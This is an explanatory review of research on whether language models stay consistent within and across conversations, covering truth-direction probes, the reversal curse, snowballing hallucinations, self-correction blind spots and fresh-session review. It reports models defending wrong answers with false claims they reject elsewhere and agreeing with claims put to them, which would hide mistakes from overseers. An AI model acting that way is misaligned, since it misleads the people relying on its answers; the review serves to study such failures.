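The earlier text might affect only what a model says, while some internal record of the facts stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record in Gemma 3 27B. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers gave the model general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, together with the right answer or the wrong one. They fitted a simple classifier to find a linear direction, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

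A direction found this way might track the answer the model is expected to give instead of the true one. The researchers tested this with three scripted exchanges in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model answers everything wrongly. Accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and wrong answers now scored higher along the direction than right ones. They therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to separate true from false whether the model was answering correctly or not.

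Next they inserted two whole conversations, neither written by Gemma, before the questions. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
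| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The internal direction changed along with the answers. Wrong answers came to score higher than right ones on questions about the conversation's topic, but the direction worked roughly as before on general facts. The question sets are small, and the consciousness percentages are consistent with a set of as few as 22 questions. Scoring the consciousness answers also means treating a denial of consciousness as correct, which is more open to dispute than the scoring of the chakra questions.

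The direction changed in much the same way whether Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation or was given one written elsewhere. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Long science-fiction stories had much less effect, even though they appeared in the model's own turn. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras partly reversed the change. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing whatever role the conversation sets up, and that its knowledge has not changed.

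The paper also cites earlier work on where such directions come from. In training text, true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that a run of false claims about chakras will continue, and the same pattern makes it agree with its first answer when that answer was right.

The researchers measured the direction only after an answer was already in place, so they can't say that it caused the answers to change. They also tested few conversations, and the shift was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and barely present in the 4-billion one. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a tester could get past self-conditioning by reading a model's internal state mid-conversation, because on the topics where the answers had changed, this measure of truth had shifted with them.

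### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

This explains why a model agrees with its earlier answers when it can see them, but not why training fails to make its answers agree when it can't. A person who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also say who her son is. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the 1,573 pairs it got right, it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though the experimenters counted at least one correct answer in ten attempts as a success.

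Tests on real celebrities are hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows what GPT-4 had read. The experimenters therefore also invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained models further on short documents about them. Each document presented the facts in one order. When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training and the model was given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases or more training documents didn't help.

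The cause is how these models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A. The reverse question requires it to predict A from B, which the sentence doesn't directly train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only on forward facts, the block of weights that would have to store the reverse facts stays at zero.

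When the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, the model can connect the two names in either direction. Berglund and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could do this without difficulty. If a user asks who Tom Cruise's mother is and then, in the same conversation, who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, the first answer contains the fact needed for the second. In a fresh context, the model has to retrieve that fact from its weights, and it may be able to do so only when the prompt names Cruise. If it can't, it can still avoid a contradiction by answering "I don't know", but a wrong guess, such as that Pfeiffer has no son, would contradict its answer in the other context.

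Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or put all the same facts in the prompt. On the invented celebrities, the model scored near the maximum on reversed questions with the facts in the prompt and near zero after training. The model also did much better with prompting on syllogisms, in which it must combine two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

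The gap between prompting and training was narrower when the facts belonged to a larger system. In a made-up hierarchy of animals and objects, training alone produced better-than-chance results on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy supported the same conclusion. Prompting still did better overall, though both methods did poorly on categories about which the model had read only one fact.

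The researchers then had a model read the training documents in a prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. Models trained on this larger set did about as well as models given the original documents in a prompt, and in many cases better. Models can therefore learn facts in a way that holds across contexts if their training data also includes the consequences of those facts.

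### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Models still recall single facts less well in reverse, but the gap has shrunk considerably. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name and asking it to fill in the name or answer a question about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They then asked about each fact in the order of the original text and in reverse. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

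A difference of nine points is far smaller than the collapse Berglund and colleagues found, but the two tests aren't equivalent. The invented celebrities appeared in only one order, whereas a real fact from Wikipedia has probably appeared elsewhere on the web in both. Newer models may do better simply because they have read more text that states the fact the other way round. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) supports this reading. It examines training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in, which does improve reversal. The study found little sign that the models had formed a single record of the fact, and its measurements fit two separate entries, one for each direction. These entries can agree if both are well learned, but they don't have to.

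Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of options. They infer that models store the connection in both directions but fail to recall it. But the list also puts the right name in the context, so the model may instead be checking that name against the fact in the direction it learned.

Reasoning may work the same way. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap between the two directions fell from nine points to two. A reasoning model can write down possible answers and test each one, which also puts them in the context. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, but their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

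Models still have difficulty answering questions that link several facts, such as where a film's director was born. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on such questions with reasoning switched off. When the facts were in the prompt under invented names, all three models were right at least 94% of the time for chains of up to three facts. When they had to recall the facts, they were right only 37–64% of the time for chains of two and at most 12% for chains of four or more, although they knew each fact on its own. Even with the facts in the prompt, two of the three models failed on chains of six, and Kimi was right 29% of the time.

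According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of models' internal workings found that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly (here, the name of the director) but does not use it in its later layers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, traced a related failure to training. Their artificial corpus included questions whose linking entity never appeared in any two-step example. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, answered almost none of these questions. A modified design answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, even while it could still recall both facts.

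A model may fail to combine facts even when they are all in its prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that read prompts of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and one asked a question. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Such models would probably show less within-context coherence on linked questions than larger commercial models, even if they could see the whole earlier conversation.

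## How can agreement inside a conversation hide a mistake?

A language model conditions on its own earlier output, so its later statements tend to fit its first answer. If the first answer is wrong, the statements that follow may all support it, so a reader who looks for contradictions in the conversation may find none.

### Answering first and justifying afterwards

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can defend a wrong answer with claims it rejects when it sees them alone. They tested ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on yes/no questions. More than 95% of the time, each model answered yes or no before giving any reasons.

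A model does a limited amount of computation before each token. Theoretical work that Zhang and colleagues cite implies, under standard assumptions, that this is not enough to test whether a large number is prime or to trace a route through a large network. A model that starts its answer to such a question with yes or no is therefore partly guessing, and it then writes an explanation to fit the guess.

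There were three tasks of 500 questions each, all at temperature 0:

- Primes: is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer was always yes, so a model that said no had to invent a factorisation.
- Senators: did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer was always no, so a model that said yes had to name someone who didn't fit.
- Flights: given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a route from one city to another? The answer was always no, so a model that said yes had to include a connection that didn't exist.

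A wrong answer came with a predictable kind of false claim. The experimenters asked the same model about that claim in a new session. For example, GPT-4 said that 9791 is not prime because it equals 13 × 751, but that product is 9763. When they asked in a new session whether 9791 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 said no.

| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own false claims rejected in a new session | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: own false claims rejected in a new session |
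|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 65.8% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT's senator claims, which raises its average to 67.4%, but the counts it gives, 98 of 153, make 64.1%.)

GPT-4 gave more wrong answers than ChatGPT on every task, yet on average it rejected more of its own false claims. Its explanations were coherent with its answers, but GPT-4 would have contradicted most of those explanations in a fresh context.

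The result on primes could come from a general habit of saying no. A model with that habit would wrongly say that the number isn't prime and then correctly reject the factor, since a prime has no factors except 1 and itself. The habit can't explain the other two tasks, where the model first said yes and then rejected its own claim.

Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the reasoning came before the answer. GPT-4's error rate was then 0% on senators, 7.4% on primes and 4.2% on flights, so the 2023 error rates probably don't apply to newer models that reason first. GPT-4 still rejected its own false claims in 55 of the 58 cases where it answered wrongly.

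### Tests on newer models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the individual claims in long answers from newer open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be false if the claim before it was false, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Errors would cluster anyway because some topics are harder than others, so the paper also compared claims only within answers that contained both true and false ones. The effect remained. This comparison is weaker evidence than a check in a new session, because one part of an answer can also be harder than another.

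Another benchmark, *MM-Snowball* (2026), covers conversations about images, but in it the questioner introduces the mistake by asking about an object that isn't in the picture. It tests whether a model accepts a user's error, which is a different weakness from defending its own.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared the two directly. Tsui gave models a question with a wrong answer already filled in, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In one version the wrong answer was in the user's message, and in the other it appeared under the model's name, as if the model had just written it. Everything else was the same. The score, which Tsui calls the blind spot, is

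1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A score of 0 means that the model recovers equally well from its own errors and a user's, and a score of 1 means that it never recovers from its own. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time after a user's error and 42.7% of the time when the same error was presented as its own. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%.

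Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with mistakes planted in the working, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had made. Fourteen open models that answer without a reasoning stage had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% over the three sets.

These models could often have corrected the error, since adding the word "Wait" after it cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better on their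 own errors than on the user's.

When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn to reply, and starting a new turn may itself prompt a check. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this possible effect from the effect of attributing the error to the user rather than the model.

The 64.5% also comes from errors that the experimenter inserted. In a second test, Tsui took mistakes that three small open models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them there. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, because a model that misses an error in both places may lack the knowledge to recognize it.

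ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected a far larger share of their own false claims in the 2023 experiment. Model strength may explain part of this for GPT-4, but probably not for ChatGPT, which was about as strong as the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models in Tsui's second test. Zhang and colleagues also asked a narrower question, about one specific claim, whereas Tsui's models had to find the mistake in a whole answer. The two studies don't show how much each difference matters, but an overseer would probably catch more mistakes by asking a model about its claims one at a time than by showing it the whole text.

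### What one transcript shows and what several show

A person or program overseeing a model can look for contradictions within one transcript or compare the model's replies to related questions across several new conversations.

| | Coherent across contexts | Not coherent across contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent within a context | One transcript: no contradiction. Several fresh transcripts: no contradiction. | One transcript: no contradiction. Several fresh transcripts: answers that clash. |
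| Not coherent within a context | One transcript: a contradiction. Several fresh transcripts: answers that agree. | One transcript: a contradiction. Several fresh transcripts: answers that clash. |

A single transcript looks the same in both cells of the top row. GPT-4's false factorisation belongs on the right because it fits the answer above it and conflicts only with the reply in the new session. The dates in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) belong there too. The paper describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for a date on three separate occasions, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and an overseer who read only one of the transcripts would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

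The top left cell contains correct answers as well as stable mistakes. ChatGPT failed to reject 214 of its 339 false claims about primes, so an overseer who compared its two sessions would have found nothing wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) draws a similar line between two kinds of error. A "semantic illusion" is a wrong output from a model that can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. A "confabulation" stays wrong whatever anyone changes short of retraining. Fresh transcripts can expose the first kind but not the second. (One failed check, as with ChatGPT's 214 claims, isn't enough to prove a confabulation, since another wording might have worked.)

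A model in the bottom left cell looks less consistent within one conversation than across several. The persona agent OpenCharacter came closest to this in the interviews with simulated people, repeating far more of its basic facts in a new session than within one. An overseer who saw only the long interview would have underestimated how stable its answers were. For a model in the bottom right cell, one transcript is enough to show that something is wrong.

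Comparing several transcripts may not help an overseer find a mistake if each one repeats the original question. GPT-4's average error rate in the three tasks was 83.4% at temperature 0 and 81.7% at temperature 0.9, so new sessions would probably have repeated most of its wrong answers about primes. The contradiction appeared because the experimenters asked about the factor instead. They could tell which answer was wrong only because they had chosen questions whose answers they knew.

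Sampling several continuations of the same transcript is a poor substitute for using fresh contexts, because each continuation starts from the same earlier mistake. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a common error detector that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, so it gave less warning of the later ones. The later claims were also nearly four times as common, with 10,900 of them against 2,858 first claims across four Qwen3 models. Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty drops almost as soon as the first false claim is in the text, while the damage lasts much longer.

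### Checking a draft with the draft out of view

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for using fresh contexts in this way. The model writes a draft, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers them, and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it said Chicago.

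The experimenters varied what the model could see while it answered the test questions. In the joint version, the draft stayed in the context. In the two-step version, the model saw all the questions together but not the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt. A last version added a step in which the model compared each separate answer with the draft and marked any inconsistency. They tested Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, on listing people by profession and birthplace, and on writing biographies, which an automatic fact-checker scored.

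| Method | Correct entries in lists | Fact-checking score for biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison step | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on both tasks but accounts for only part of the gain. On biographies, the joint version, which kept the draft in view, improved the score by 4.9 points, and hiding the draft added another 2.9. The comparison step added the most, 7.7 points. It checks consistency between contexts by comparing a statement from the draft with an answer the model gave without seeing the draft.

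Llama also answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual people correctly, while only about 17% of the people in its draft lists fitted the description. Part of that difference arises because recalling where a named person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given city. Question difficulty also explains part of the difference that Zhang and colleagues found, because they compared a hard question in one session with an easy one in another.

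On the lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong entries per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. Zhang and colleagues checked claims with yes/no questions. If ChatGPT had the same tendency there, it would have accepted some claims it could have recognised as false, and the rejection rates in the first table would be too low.

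Separate questions can't help when the model's knowledge is wrong in every context. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about engineering, where facts are specialised and change often, and warns that without outside data the method may confirm a wrong answer. A later approach, *Do I Really Know?* (2026), trains a model to question its own answer, reply to that question, answer the original question again and judge whether its two answers agree. The model does all this in a single text, so it can still see its first answer. This arrangement did worst among the versions that Dhuliawala and colleagues compared.

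### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the idea on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, mostly about software and all in Korean. Song planted five errors in each of these 30 artifacts, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed each artifact, either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh session that contained only the artifact. Song ran each condition three times.

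The score was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of reported problems that were planted errors and the share of planted errors that the review reported. As first published, F1 was 24.6% in the session that produced the work and 28.6% in a fresh one, with p = 0.008. Song repeats these figures in *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), but the p-value came from the first run alone.

In October 2026, Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* reported an audit of the records. In the third run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the problem descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited output and excluded the run.

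| F1 | Producing session | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 25.7% | 37.2% |
| Run 2 | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Run 3 | 19.4% (excluded) | 23.7% |
| Average as first published | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| Average after the exclusion | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The remaining difference of 1.5 points is not significant (p = 0.26). With the doubtful run included, the same test would give p = 0.043, so the original claim depends on that run. The scores also vary widely. On the same artifacts, the fresh-session score fell by more than 13 points between the first and third runs, and the producing session did better in the second. No raw output survives for the other runs either, so Song describes them as unverified. The same author did the experiment and the audit, and none of this work has been peer reviewed.

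The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that a single review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the session that produced the work. The fresh review had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for the second review, which the model wrote with its first review in view (p = 0.004). But the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, so the language differed as well as the context. The scoring program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have put the English ones at a disadvantage, and Song can't say which way the overall bias runs. The data are compatible with a modest benefit from a fresh session, but also with no benefit over a single review in the original session.

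In Song's experiment on repeated reviews, adding a second review that saw only the artifact raised the share of planted errors found from 52.9% to 62.0% but lowered F1 from 37.6% to 26.3%. (These figures are higher than those in the table because they come from a more generous scoring program.) Song concludes that extra rounds add noise, but the scoring counted a second report of the same planted error as a mistake, and two independent reviews naturally report some of the same errors. False alarms nearly doubled, from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact, but so did the total number of reports. The paper's average counts imply that 56% of reports were false alarms after one review and 53% after two.

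Two fresh reviews by the same model also tend to miss the same things. In the October paper, two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

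## Does consistency across separate queries improve with scale?

In most published tests, stronger models contradict themselves less across separate queries. Part of this improvement comes from rising accuracy. After correcting for accuracy, some improvement remains on some tasks but not others. Few studies vary only the number of parameters, and most compare successive releases or models that differ in general capability.

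### Number sequences with more than one valid answer

Bartsch and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 in 2023. The models are obsolete, but the study's design avoids a problem with many later tests by using questions with several correct answers, so two correct answers can still contradict each other.

The sequence 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19, under the rule 4x + 3, or with 15, under a rule that multiplies x by 3 and takes the bitwise OR of the result and 3. The model gave the next number in one context and the rule, as a line of Python code, in another. The pair counted as consistent if the rule produced both the original sequence and the model's next number. Every prompt listed the permitted forms of rule and some worked examples, and the temperature was 0.

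The accuracy columns below come from a separate test on sequences with only one valid answer.

| Model | Accuracy, next number | Accuracy, rule | Consistency | Consistency expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65.95% | 31.18% | 66.86% | 8.50% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 77.56% | 50.25% | 74.68% | 10.02% |
| gpt-4 | 78.64% | 59.05% | 82.22% | 15.22% |

The chance figure estimates how often an equally accurate model would be consistent if it picked at random among the valid answers in each context. If a sequence has two valid continuations, each with its own rule, a model that never makes mistakes but picks at random will be consistent half the time. Mistakes lower the rate further.

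The published baseline is probably too low because it uses text-davinci-003's 31.18% accuracy on the other set, where only the exact function counted as right. On the ambiguous sequences, a rule counts as consistent only if it reproduces the original sequence, so the model must have found a workable rule for at least 66.86% of them. Still, all three models scored above 50%, the consistency expected from a model that always finds valid rules but picks randomly between two.

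A shared preference for simple patterns could explain such results. Suppose a model picks the ordinary arithmetic answer for 85% of sequences in each context, and its choices in the two contexts are otherwise unrelated. With two options, its answers would match 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), about the same as gpt-3.5-turbo's rate. Its answers would be coherent across contexts only because the model favours the same kind of answer in both.

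Bartsch and colleagues also told the models to choose randomly whenever several answers fitted, or to give a continuation and a rule that matched. Neither instruction changed the share of consistent pairs much.

Bartsch and colleagues could examine the answers a model had not chosen only for text-davinci-003, the one model whose token probabilities OpenAI's interface still showed. The valid continuations it had not chosen almost always ranked above every wrong one. For rules, this was true at most 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that a model can be consistent and still compute several possible answers.

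The median log probability was about −13.8 for valid continuations the model had not chosen and −20.7 for wrong ones. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. The model therefore ranked valid alternatives above wrong ones, but in a typical case it would almost never have produced either, even at temperature 1. It may have been more evenly split on some sequences, which the median would not show.

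The researchers showed each model its own rule and continuation and asked whether they matched. The two older models overestimated their consistency, while gpt-4 underestimated its own. Although gpt-4 was the most consistent of the three, at least one of the older models judged its own consistency more accurately.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the results show that consistency rose with capability but give little evidence about the effect of parameter count. Bartsch and colleagues think ordinary training and training on human feedback caused the rise, but they can't rule out that OpenAI trained the models to be consistent.

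### Why accuracy raises agreement

If a model answers two wordings of the same two-option question independently, each with accuracy r, its answers agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², the earlier formula for two yes/no answers. With four options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/3.

| Accuracy | Agreement, two options | Agreement, four options |
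|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 52% | 41% |
| 70% | 58% | 52% |
| 80% | 68% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 81% |

A model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy gains 30 points of agreement on two-option questions and 40 on four-option ones. Agreement rises faster at higher accuracy. On two-option questions, each point of accuracy adds about 1.6 points of agreement at 90% accuracy, compared with 0.4 at 60%.

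Agreement above the figures in the table doesn't prove that the model connects the two questions, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest. Its accuracy and its agreement are both 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, and that agreement is eight points higher than the formula gives. Real question sets nearly always mix easy and hard questions, so real models' agreement will usually be higher than the formula gives.

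### Paraphrased questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question, then recorded each model's most likely answer to the original and to each paraphrase. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six versions for roughly 70–85% of questions.

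The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on a benchmark with the share of questions it answered consistently. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so less accurate models tended to be more consistent. Among models with 16 to 150 billion, it was +0.79.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely process the question, though they add that this doesn't explain why the models that repeat answers most are also the most often wrong. Their accuracy table suggests a simpler cause, which is that some small models give the same option number, such as "1", to nearly every question. Four of the small models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, and two others differ from them by one point on one benchmark. Unrelated models would be unlikely to match so closely unless they all chose the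 same option and their accuracy was the share of questions with the right answer in that position. Such models are consistent under paraphrase despite their low accuracy, which lowers the correlation for small models.

The arithmetic above predicts the positive correlation among large models, since accurate models agree with themselves more. The correlation is also between consistency and accuracy within one size group, so it doesn't measure the effect of size. The group contains only eight or nine models, depending on whether GPT-4o mini counts as large, because OpenAI hasn't published its size.

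Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of size better in *Same Question, Different Answers* by testing six models from one family, Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and maths problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, about eight per question on GSM8K, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The models always gave their most likely answer.

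The researchers graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and each maths answer as correct or incorrect. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade for the paraphrases.

| Qwen3 size | SimpleQA | SimpleQA, with reasoning | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, with reasoning | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
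| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 28.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 13.7% | 23.1% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, mismatch fell as models grew, and reasoning lowered it further. On TruthfulQA and the maths problems, most of the decline had occurred by 14 billion parameters. Without reasoning, the 32-billion model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one on all three of these benchmarks.

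SimpleQA does not fit the trend. Without reasoning, the smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate because it declined to answer 90% of the questions, and it got none right. With reasoning, it declined only 38%, and its mismatch rate tripled. Even the 32-billion-parameter model answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly. On this benchmark, the rate mostly depends on whether a model attempts an answer. It also doesn't count contradictions between two wrong answers, because both get the same grade.

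The mismatch rate is an incomplete measure for stronger models too. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 94.2% of the problems in their original wording but only 67.9% in every wording. The smallest model solved 62.7% in the original wording and 22.2% in every wording.

Faghih and colleagues report how often two randomly drawn wordings of the same question get different grades, which allows a rough correction for accuracy. If errors fell at random over questions and wordings, two grades would differ with probability 2a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy averaged over all wordings. The next table compares the reported rate with this probability on GSM8K, without reasoning.

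| Qwen3 size | Average accuracy | Wordings disagree, observed | Wordings disagree, errors at random | Observed as share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.3% | 23% | 49% | 47% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 16% | 35% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 85.6% | 12% | 25% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 87.0% | 11% | 23% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 89.0% | 9% | 20% | 46% |

Disagreement fell by more than half, but it stayed at just under half of what random errors would produce. So on these problems, the larger models were more consistent by about as much as would be expected from their higher accuracy. The same holds for the four smallest models with reasoning switched on, whose disagreement was between 47% and 49% of what random errors would produce.

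The factual benchmarks give a different result. With three grades, the disagreement expected by chance is one minus the sum of the squared shares of the grades. On TruthfulQA, observed disagreement was 31–36% of that figure for the three smallest models and about 24% for the three largest. On SimpleQA, the percentage fell from 51% at 1.7 billion parameters to 33% at 8 billion and then stopped improving. The larger models were therefore more consistent than their mix of grades would predict about whether to answer and, on TruthfulQA, about whether they got it right.

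Flawed paraphrases may hide some improvement with scale on the maths problems. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases they examined. If the other 7.6% were all flawed and were distributed independently, nearly half of the question sets would contain at least one flawed paraphrase. A paraphrase that changes the problem makes a strong model look inconsistent when it answers both versions correctly. When the researchers also required GPT-5.4-mini to approve each paraphrase, the mismatch rate fell from 4.1% to 2.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model but rose from 17.7% to 19.2% for the smallest model. The gap between small and large models is therefore probably wider than in the original figures.

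In the older study, by contrast, when Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five chains of reasoning and vote on the answer, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% and consistency fell by about 7%. Some of those models could not follow the instruction reliably, whereas Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to reason.

### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, proposed a more formal correction for accuracy. They used pairs of slightly different questions whose answers depend on the same knowledge, such as which of two plant genera has more species and which has fewer. They defined consistency as the share of pairs in which both answers are correct, so a pair of matching wrong answers doesn't count.

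Suppose a test has n pairs and a model gets a of the 2n answers right. The a right answers can fall among the questions in C(2n, a) ways, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. The number of ways that leave exactly c pairs fully right is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully right pairs. The second counts the ways to choose the pairs with exactly one right answer, and the third the ways to choose which answer in each of those pairs is right. Dividing their product by C(2n, a) gives the probability of exactly c fully right pairs if the errors fall at random. Relative consistency is the probability of getting c or fewer. A value near 100% means that an equally accurate model with random errors would rarely get more pairs fully right.

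If a model answers eight of the ten questions in five pairs correctly, for example, the two errors can fall in 45 ways. In five of them, both errors are in the same pair, so four pairs are fully right. In the other 40, three pairs are fully right. A model with four fully right pairs has a relative consistency of 100%, and a model with three has 40/45, or 89%. Even the worst outcome scores 89%, so the measure is not very informative on very small tests.

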